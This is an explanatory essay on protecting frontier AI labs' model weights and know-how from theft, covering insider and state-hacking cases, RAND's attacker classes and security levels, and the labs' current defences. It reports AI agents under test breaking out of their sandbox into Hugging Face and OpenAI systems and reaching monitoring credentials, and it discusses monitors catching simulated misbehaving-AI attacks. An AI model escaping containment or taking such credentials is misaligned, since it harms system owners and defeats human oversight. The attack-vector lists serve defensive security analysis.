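Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took AI secrets without hacking anything. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account on Google's cloud service. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered the chips, networking and software behind the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. Ding was secretly running a start-up in China at the time, and told investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Tucker (2024) reports in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade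 secrets for Chinese firms* that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts that August, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, plus more than $189,000 in restitution, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex.

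The case therefore doesn't prove that a state stole anything, but it does show how little skill an insider needs. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for nearly a year at one of the world's most security-conscious companies. It is less clear what Ding could have built. He had plans for a supercomputer but no factory to make the chips, and he was still seeking investors when he left Google.

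Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a company on its own is poorly placed to rule out a state's involvement, and a private thief can sell to a state. No account of the breach covers how long the hacker had access or whether anyone used the material.

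Data has also leaked from the labs' suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company, had taken the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers. Such a list is mainly useful for writing convincing phishing emails.

### How victims find out

| Theft | Time before the victim knew | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, atomic bomb | about 8 years | American codebreakers read old Soviet messages |
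| Chinese hackers, NXP | a little over 2 years | investigators were helping another victim |
| Ding, Google | about 19 months | Google learned that he had presented a start-up in Beijing |
| Russian hackers, Microsoft | 6 or 7 weeks | Microsoft's security team detected them |
| Chinese hackers, Microsoft | at least a month | the State Department noticed odd access to its email |

Hackers took chip designs from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, but the company saw little risk that anyone could use them to copy its products, according to SC Magazine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor. Security experts investigating a break-in at an airline found connections coming from NXP's network, according to Van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*.

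The State Department caught the 2023 intrusion partly because it paid Microsoft extra for a detailed log of who opened which mailbox, and had written its own alert based on that log. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have the log. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key. It published the wrong explanation and took six months to correct it. Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier than the company thought.

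The table includes only discovered thefts, so it probably makes victims look better at detecting theft than they are. A lab that took two years to find an intruder, as NXP did, could lose several generations of models in that time.

### What four states can do now

In its March 2025 annual threat assessment, the US intelligence community called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks. That August, agencies from 13 countries described a Chinese campaign that had been breaking into telephone and internet companies around the world since at least 2021. The hackers got in through known flaws that the companies hadn't fixed, and the agencies had not seen them use any zero-days.

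According to the same US assessment, Russia has repeatedly succeeded in spying on sensitive targets and has tried to gain a foothold in American infrastructure before any conflict. In May 2025, Western agencies accused Russian military intelligence of a long campaign against logistics and technology companies, including those that deliver aid to Ukraine.

North Korea hacks largely for money. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The thieves got in through a digital wallet supplier. North Korea also places people inside companies. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said North Korean IT workers had used false identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. In one case, someone in the scheme copied restricted files from a defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

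Iran looks like the weakest of the four against a well-defended target. In June of that year, US agencies warned that Iranian hackers often choose victims because they have outdated software or default passwords.

These assessments come from the four countries' rivals, and they measure the threat each state poses, which isn't quite the same as its skill. But China and Russia have both broken into Microsoft, which has far more security staff than any AI start-up.

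### The missing case: stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none has come to light in the year since. RAND counted leaks from Meta and Mistral, but these differed from theft. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, one of whom apparently passed it on. Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer.

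A theft could easily have happened without the public hearing of it. Even the lab might not know. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that experts at a 2025 roundtable thought leading labs were vulnerable to undetected break-ins, partly because the labs had limited visibility into their own systems. A lab that did know might keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year. The thief would also have good reason to keep quiet. The public learned only in 2007 that George Koval, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, was a Soviet agent.

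Ladish argues that most state hacking never becomes public, because most of the names on leaked NSA target lists don't appear in public reports of break-ins. This probably overstates how much hacking stays secret, since being on a target list doesn't mean the NSA got in.

The silence is stronger evidence against a theft if thefts are likely to become public. Suppose you thought there was a 20% chance that someone had stolen a frontier model's weights. If a theft had only a 30% chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 15%. If it had an 80% chance, your estimate should fall below 5%. The cases above suggest that the chance of a theft becoming public is closer to 30%, at least when the thief is a careful state.

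The distillation campaigns of summer 2026 are better evidence against a theft, because Chinese companies would have had little reason to run them if they already had Claude's weights. But the campaigns are weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence agencies have, since an agency that stole a model might not share it with companies that could reveal the theft.

### Which attackers would AI help most?

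AI would have made little difference to many of these thefts. Fuchs, Hall, Ding and the Samsung researcher already had access to what they took, and guessing passwords was automated long ago. But the 2023 attack on Microsoft depended on a flaw that the company had missed, and AI models are good at finding flaws like that. A model could also have searched for passwords in the emails that the Russians stole, much faster than a person could.

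Ladish thinks the strongest states can already break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive, so they have to choose which ones to attack. A zero-day can cost millions of dollars to develop and may become useless once somebody notices it. Cheaper zero-days would let these states attack more targets at once. But a frontier lab is probably already near the top of their lists, so the extra capacity would mostly endanger other organisations, including the lab's smaller suppliers.

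Lapsus$, a loose group made up largely of teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft and data from the chip designer Nvidia in 2022. According to Ladish, it did so mostly by tricking people, without zero-days or advanced tools. Lapsus$ is an example of the moderately skilled attackers who add the most risk in the loop calculation. A similar group that could also find new software flaws would be much more dangerous.

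There are also many more groups at this level than top intelligence agencies. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises one top agency's yearly chance of stealing from a lab from 60% to 70%, and raises the chance for each of five weaker groups from 2% to 10%. If the groups' chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds rises from about 10% to 41%. In this example, the top agency is still the most likely to succeed, but the weaker groups account for most of the added risk.

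Strong attackers also have an advantage after the theft. China, unlike a criminal gang, has the data centres and engineers to run a stolen model at scale. AI may help thieves use stolen secrets sooner by explaining the code and documents to their engineers.

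## What would it take to stop each kind of attacker?

Defences that could have kept out the teenagers of Lapsus$ might not have stopped Chinese state hackers, and no firewall would have stopped the Samsung researcher who copied out manufacturing steps by hand. RAND's 2024 study of model weights sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), lists the ways they could reach a lab's weights, and describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level should stop the class of attacker with the same number.

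### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies operations rather than organisations, so a skilled gang's casual attempt counts as OC2. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | one, with limited security skills | several days | $1,000 | nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | one capable hacker | several weeks | $10,000 | their own hacking tools and servers |
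| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major hacking infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the lab |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, including hackers, spies and burglars | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | infrastructure and access built up over decades |

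The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. These states are less constrained than the budgets suggest, because reusing tools they have already built costs them little.

RAND's OC3 category includes both crime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled researchers. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, although the controls only partly overlap.

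### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. With their help, it listed 38 attack vectors, or methods of attack. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. RAND included the rest because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts knew of cases that weren't public.

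| Category | Vectors | What attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | exploit flaws that the target hasn't patched, flaws with no complete patch, single zero-days, or a large stock of zero-days |
| Stealing credentials | 4 | trick staff, guess passwords, find exposed ones, or turn limited access into wider access |
| Undermining access control | 4 | exploit weak encryption, deliberate backdoors, code flaws or stolen keys in the login system itself |
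| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | find wrong settings, poorly guarded copies, or less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | find or plant flaws in machine-learning software, use a prompt to run code, or copy a model through its answers by extraction or distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | reach networks with no internet connection, read signals that equipment gives off, or tap lines |
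| Physical access | 7 | reach machines directly, plant devices, get at devices elsewhere, evade locks, defeat tamper protection, break in armed, or send in the military |
| Supply chain | 3 | go through equipment and services, borrowed code, or vendors who hold information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | bribe or persuade staff, threaten them, place a candidate, gain leverage over the company, or get its leaders to grant access |

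The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They imagined a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. If a method was meant to beat a particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, they assumed the company had that defence. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The ratings also took into account whether attackers would accept the cost and risk.

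RAND sent draft scores back to the experts for correction and brought some together to debate the results. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. Opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but a lot on signals leaking from equipment and on large stocks of zero-days. They also varied more for OC4 and OC5 than for weaker attackers, which is unsurprising because many of the national security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

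Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A lab worried only about criminals and insiders could ignore these eight, at least in 2024.

### Five security levels

RAND assigned each control to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks, counting any score above 1 as feasible. It then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level also includes all the controls from the levels below it.

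In describing the levels, RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next but gives no prices or timetables, so the last column of the table also draws on the follow-up report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The column's one price comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author.

| Level | Should stop | Typical controls | Cost and time |
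|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | encrypted weights, multifactor login, antivirus software, regular updates | low, because standard products do most of the work |
| SL2 | most opportunistic professionals | weights only on servers, hardware login keys, logs of all access, outside security reviews | modest; most organisations could do it quickly |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | very few people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, checks for insiders, two independent layers of defence | noticeable limits on how staff work; labs can start now |
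| SL4 | most standard state operations | isolated storage, hardware caps on outgoing data, chips that protect weights in use, four independent layers | slower work and changes to data centres; long preparation |
| SL5 | most top-priority state operations | a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers | years of work, probably with government help; tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities |

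A lab can reach SL2 by applying well-known security measures thoroughly. SL3 is harder because the lab has to assume that the attacker is already inside, has a zero-day, or has studied the lab's systems more closely than its own engineers have. At SL4, the lab stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that no off-the-shelf defence could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

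Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. A lab with excellent software security can still have its model stolen through a forgotten backup or a bribed technician.

### Levels for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five classes of attacker to training methods and know-how, based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees.

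A lab can ban weights from laptops, which rules out every attack that depends on stealing or infecting a laptop. It can't do the same for ideas, which are spread across its staff and their devices. A lab's own AI tools can also leak ideas, since a coding assistant with access to everything may show someone code from a project they have no permission to see. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and tampered open-source software.

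The main defence is to divide the secrets so that nobody knows all of them. At level 2, a lab shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it sets up formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. At level 4, it adds encryption between compartments, a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the lab, and rules about staff's private lives, such as having to report personal relationships. At level 5, nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

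These rules slow research more than guarding a file does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore accept that a lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2. Such a lab might stop a foreign agency from stealing its model but fail to stop a crime syndicate or an unhappy employee from stealing the insights needed to build the next one.

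### Building level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Its members include security staff from the labs, government specialists and data centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements that take years to prepare for.

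The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the most capable models sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and signed can run there, so researchers can't log in and experiment. AI agents run research experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. The buildings have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort, and two cleared people must be present at all times.

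Government secrecy rules are hard to apply to AI companies. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that official clearances take too long, that many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The draft proposes private background checks and secure offices in places like San Francisco, with encrypted links to the data centres. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that either will work, because private companies may be unable to vet people well enough without government help, and a capable state may be able to break into long-distance links.

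A model on an isolated network can't serve the public. Thiergart asked whether labs could still run models for users under SL5. The draft is mainly meant for a lab close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. SL5 could therefore protect the next model before its release, when a thief would gain most from stealing it. To sell the model, the lab would have to put copies somewhere less secure.

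Another obstacle is that a model's weights have to be unencrypted while a chip is calculating with them, so an attacker who controls the computer around the chip may be able to read them. Confidential computing uses hardware that decrypts data only inside a sealed-off part of the processor and can prove which code is running there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. It ranked fourth for importance among all AI security priorities in the 2026 survey by Gekker and colleagues, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth.

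Current chips fall short of what SL5 needs. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to help seal off memory and check code, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak the weights. Chip makers have to design protections in from the start, which takes years, so a lab that waits until it needs SL5 will ask for them too late.

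Public standards are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, compares threats with existing protections and makes basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that, except at classified sites, current standards rarely require enough protection against signals leaking from equipment.

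Nevo doubts that the market will pay for SL5. Companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind them. Nevo proposes that the US government first build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model that is found after training to be too dangerous to leave where it is.

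### How AI can lower a lab's level

A lab's security level depends on which class of attacker it can stop, so the level can fall even if nothing at the lab changes. Suppose a lab's controls can barely stop an OC3 gang of ten hackers. If AI lets those ten people work like an OC4 team, the controls no longer stop them, and a lab that was at SL3 last year is now at SL2. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen less-resourced attackers in this way.

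AI would have to close a large gap. Ten people working for four months put in 40 person-months, while 100 people working for a year put in 1,200, or 30 times as much. AI agents can supply a lot of extra labour cheaply, and a later section covers the evidence on whether their work is good enough. But agents can't give a gang legal cover, a tap on a telephone network or a spy who joined the lab five years ago. A gang with good agents might match a state agency at hacking but remain far behind it in these other ways.

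Help with digital hacking alone may be enough, because 15 of the 38 attack vectors are ordinary digital hacking and a thief needs only one complete route to the weights. Zero-days matter most. RAND requires four independent layers of defence at SL4, up from two at SL3, because state agencies have large numbers of zero-days. If a model can find zero-days in bulk for a criminal gang, two layers will no longer be enough against criminals either.

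Suppose a lab has two independent layers of defense, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each. The attacker gets through both 1% of the time. If AI raises the chance per layer to 32%, the attacker gets through both about 10% of the time, and the lab needs four layers to get back to about 1%. Dean's AI 2027 forecast required a 95% chance of stopping an OC3 attacker for level 3, so with two layers the lab would no longer qualify.

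One could instead say that a gang of ten is still OC3, whatever tools it uses. In that case the lab's required level stays the same, but the list of controls for that level has to grow, because under RAND's method a control moves from SL4 to SL3 as soon as the attack it blocks becomes feasible for OC3. The vectors to watch are the eight that only states could use in 2024. Either way the lab has to do more, and a major model release may make its earlier rating out of date. A lab can install a software patch in days, but secure buildings and chips take years.

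### A cap on outgoing data

Some controls hold up much better than others as attackers improve. A cap on outgoing data limits how fast anything can leave the systems that hold the weights. The time a thief needs to copy a model over the network is:

time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

The draft SL5 standard sets no figure for the cap, so the numbers below are illustrative. They assume that the model is two terabytes, the size in Dean's forecast, and that each conversation needs 200 bytes a second, or about 50 tokens.

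| Permitted rate | Time to copy the weights | Conversations the cap allows at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 5 million |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 500,000 |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 50,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 7.6 months | 500 |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 50 |

A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out the lab's own traffic, and somebody would notice. A thief who took only 1% of it would need 100 times as long. At that rate, stealing a model that serves 5,000 conversations at once inside a lab would take more than six years, by which time the model would be obsolete, but stealing a released model that serves five million at once through a single outlet would take a little over two days. If the lab split the service equally among 100 buildings, the thief would need almost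 eight months in any one of them, but the lab would have to guard all 100.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right, but about different models. A tight cap suits a model that a few thousand employees use but is impractical for one with millions of customers.

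The cap must also be tighter if the lab takes longer to find intruders. The Russian hackers at Microsoft went unnoticed for up to seven weeks. The cap would have to be below about 470 kilobytes a second to keep a thief who used the full allowance from finishing in that time. It would have to be about 30 kilobytes a second, enough for only 150 conversations, to stop intruders like those at NXP, who stayed for more than two years.

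The formula doesn't include the attacker's skill, but a hacking model could still help an attacker switch off the cap. For this reason, RAND and Thiergart et al. want the cap built into hardware, where someone who has taken over the software can't reach it. A model could also help an intruder stay hidden for longer. Research on compressing weights also shortens the copying time.

A tight cap would also prevent the lab from training one model across several sites, because that requires moving huge amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues would require large transfers to be carried on encrypted drives, and they speculate that some kinds of training could work with one delivery a day. Thieves could then try to steal the drives, though they would also need the keys.

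A cap does almost nothing to protect smaller secrets. At one megabyte a second, a kilobyte describing a key training method gets out in a thousandth of a second. Ten thousand transcripts, roughly the number Anthropic considers enough for a successful distillation attack, would take less than seven minutes at 40 kilobytes each. The lab can make those transcripts less useful by removing the model's reasoning before they leave the enclave, which also saves capacity.

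### Disagreements about the levels

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the highest security level. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, much of the money spent on SL5 would be wasted. RAND took a middle position, describing SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Thiergart responds to the pessimists that even imperfect defences can make an attack much more expensive. That is a good reason to build them if the attacker has other targets, but a weaker one if a state wants a particular model at almost any price.

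Experts were similarly split over whether the most demanding measures were worthwhile. Some said that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Among the experts on algorithmic insights, those from intelligence backgrounds mostly saw shielded rooms and soundproofing as essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Nevo tries to avoid the dispute by asking for the tools to be developed now and leaving the decision to use them for later. This makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years, but it doesn't protect anything in the meantime.

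A single security level can also hide gaps in a lab's defenses. A lab might stop skilled hackers but not its own staff, which would make it neither a proper SL3 nor a typical SL2. RAND's SL3 includes controls against both, so a lab that meets only half of them hasn't reached it. A list of which attackers such a lab can stop, and by which routes, would be more informative than a single level.

Any list of controls can turn into a box-ticking exercise. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. It also says that without a shared scale, labs can mean very different things by "good security". Someone still has to check that labs meet the controls. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief approve its secure buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such approval provides much assurance.

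Attacking the lab would be a more convincing check. Nevo wants US intelligence and military hackers to attack the most important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and borrowed insider credentials. If some teams had only the budget and staff of an OC3 group but could use the latest models, the tests would also show whether the lab's SL3 controls still stop the attackers they are meant to stop.

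## How well protected are the leading labs today?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out most criminals but can't reliably keep out a determined state. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the story, according to Faisal.

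### The December ratings

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked closely at both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this is well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs' spending on security doesn't match the risks they describe. In her view, they could do much more and should be required to.

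Anthropic objects that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, because a lab's level can depend on details an outsider can't see, such as a forgotten backup or who can switch off a control. But an outsider can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths. Anthropic also conceded in its August risk report that its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It added that no frontier developer can yet stop states that use new chains of zero-days.

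The remaining disagreement is whether the labs are at level 3 or slightly below it. A state can probably get in either way. The difference matters more for the theft loop, because released models add the most risk by helping moderately skilled attackers, whom level 3 is supposed to stop.

### What Anthropic protects against

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company gives its stronger models ASL-3 protections (AI Safety Level 3, which isn't the same as RAND's level 3). These should protect the weights against most criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, as well as "unsophisticated" insiders. They don't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups that have a state's backing or resources and can build new attacks out of zero-days.

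A released model could add many more attackers to that last excluded group. If it let another 30 gangs find zero-days and combine them into new attacks, Anthropic's protections might no longer stop those gangs, even if every control still worked as designed.

The February report lists ten notable controls.

| Control | How it protects the weights |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice |
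| Approval by a second employee | one dishonest or hacked employee can't get access alone |
| Approved software only | malware can't run on staff devices |
| Hardware login keys | a fake login page can't collect what an attacker needs |
| Approved devices only | attackers can't log in from their own computers |
| Storage restrictions | nobody can save weights to outside cloud storage |
| Hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | stolen access soon expires |
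| Separated networks | a break-in at one system doesn't open the others |
| Central monitoring | software looks for unusual activity across all systems |
| Location checks | stolen credentials don't work from an attacker's network |

Four of these (the login keys, approved devices, hourly logins and location checks) mainly protect against stolen credentials. They would do less against an intruder who took over an employee's approved computer while the employee was using it, because the intruder's requests would come from the right device in the right place. An attacker might use a zero-day to take over the computer, so better hacking models weaken these four controls more than they help anyone steal passwords.

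Anthropic limits outgoing data at the network level, whereas RAND wants such limits built into hardware. Anthropic doesn't say what rate it allows.

The August report lists the same ten controls. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Blacking them out is reasonable because they could point attackers to weaknesses, but it leaves the public unable to tell how well the controls work. Zvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but didn't. The public therefore has RAND's assessment, made without inside access, and Anthropic's own, which covers events only up to 15 July.

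Anthropic also has few people checking what its monitors find. In February, an AI supervisor was flagging about 10,000 actions a week by Claude Code, the coding agent that employees use. Other models discarded most of the false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. By August, people were reviewing about 50 cases a week. In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks by a misbehaving AI, but an outsider who had hijacked an agent might behave differently.

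When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it admitted to mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged these mistakes tolerable for that model but said the same standard of care would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Four months later, the company revealed that it had a more capable model, Model 2.

### Who counts as an insider?

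Anthropic's protections do not cover theft by "sophisticated" insiders, the people best placed to steal model weights. The term includes anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A technician with no hacking experience can therefore count as a sophisticated insider.

Some of the ten controls, such as approval by a second person, would still hinder these people. But RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders who already have access. If Anthropic can't stop such insiders, it hasn't fully reached level 3, however good its defences against outside hackers are.

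The definition also led to an argument on LessWrong, an online forum, about people who don't work for Anthropic. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A critic pointed out that some of the cloud companies' staff can reach the machines that process the weights. If they count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic's promise to stop corporate spies doesn't apply to them, even though Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in AI.

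An Anthropic employee replied that hardly anyone at these partners has authorised access to the weights. The critic agreed but thought this was irrelevant, because the definition refers to access to the machines and doesn't mention authorisation. The critic estimated that hundreds of people have both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights. Neither side persuaded the other.

The critic did accept that authorisation comes in degrees. A cloud engineer might have permission to maintain a machine, but not to copy weights to another machine or work on the weights without leaving a record. Anthropic could then treat an unrecorded copy as a breach, no matter who made it. This seems more useful than arguing over who is an insider, since security depends on how much each person could do before anyone noticed.

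Even a small rate of disloyalty is dangerous in a group this size. If 300 people could reach the machines and each had a 0.1% chance of being willing to help a thief, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was willing. At 0.5%, the lower of the two rates Dean assumed for lab staff, the chance would be 78%. A willing person would still have to get past the other controls, but a spy agency could try to recruit whoever faces the fewest.

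### The stolen key of April 2026

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a kind of password that lets programs send requests to a model. According to the commentary on the August report, the key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. This appears to be the April break-in described earlier.

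Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning of the problem and closed the route the same day. The contractors hadn't reached any weights or customer data. This is close to the best response a lab can make to stolen access, but it would have come far too late to stop a theft of weights, because a thief with two weeks could copy a two-terabyte model at only 1.7 megabytes a second.

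Two weeks of access can also be enough for distillation. One request every two minutes, day and night, would produce about 10,000 transcripts, which is roughly what Anthropic thinks a successful distillation attack needs. Nothing public suggests that the contractors did this.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, which also puts frontier labs at about level 3, treats the April break-in as perhaps the most significant of several recent security lapses at Anthropic. The break-in shows how much the company depends on its suppliers. About 50,000 people gave feedback on Claude's answers through outside vendors between May 2025 and April 2026. Only the vendors had vetted these workers. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for all of this work, and the setting that turned them off also stopped the company from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved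 conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Still, a spy would probably find it much easier to become one of 50,000 vendor workers than to get a job at Anthropic.

### Break-ins at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. They also broke into OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Such credentials might help an intruder avoid detection.

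The agents had an advantage over an outside hacker because they started on a machine that OpenAI had given them. But a lab at level 3 has to assume that an attacker is already inside, and should be able to contain one. On 19 July, the agents found a flaw in the Linux machine underneath their test environment. Somebody had recently made the flaw public, so it wasn't a zero-day. Criminals also read about newly published flaws, and AI can help them build working attacks sooner, so a lab has to install updates faster than it used to.

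Two months later, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, hacked OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Getting into a company is only the first step of the theft loop, and it is much easier than reaching the weights and copying them out. Three skilled people might have managed it without AI, given more time. But they had far fewer resources than a state, and a firm of that size is close to the kind of attacker that both companies say they can handle.

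### The other labs

Outsiders have less information about the other labs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades and ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth. The grades cover safety as a whole, so a company could do well and still guard its weights poorly. Mistral came last, and code apparently from Mistral leaked in May, but a single case is weak evidence that the grades reflect security.

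Google DeepMind's safety policy uses RAND's scale. The early 2025 version recommended about level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and about level 4 for one that can fully automate it. These are targets for future models, so they don't show how secure the company is now. Dean thought Google might already have reached level 3 for weights by the end of 2024. Google has run its own data centres for decades and designs many of its own chips. This gives it more control over its hardware than a lab that rents, but Ding still took Google's secrets for almost a year.

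In 2024, OpenAI described some of its protections, including limits on traffic leaving its research systems and a rule that more than one person must approve access to research weights. These resemble two of Anthropic's ten controls. xAI claimed in 2025 that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its most important model information. Anthropic's claim is roughly the same, and both exclude the same state attackers.

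Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, but they still have unreleased models and training methods to protect. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included secret keys and users' chats. Even amateurs can exploit a mistake like this, though DeepSeek closed the database quickly and may have improved its security a great deal since.

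### Help from former spies

Labs have also recruited people who used to work in intelligence. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board and its new Safety and Security Committee. In 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council that included a former deputy director of the CIA. Directors and advisers can tell a company what to look for and which specialists to hire, but they don't investigate suspicious employees themselves.

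This experience is most useful against spies who work through people. Someone who has recruited agents for a living knows which employees a foreign intelligence service would approach and what a planted job candidate might look like. Few software engineers have had to think about this, and better firewalls can't replace that knowledge.

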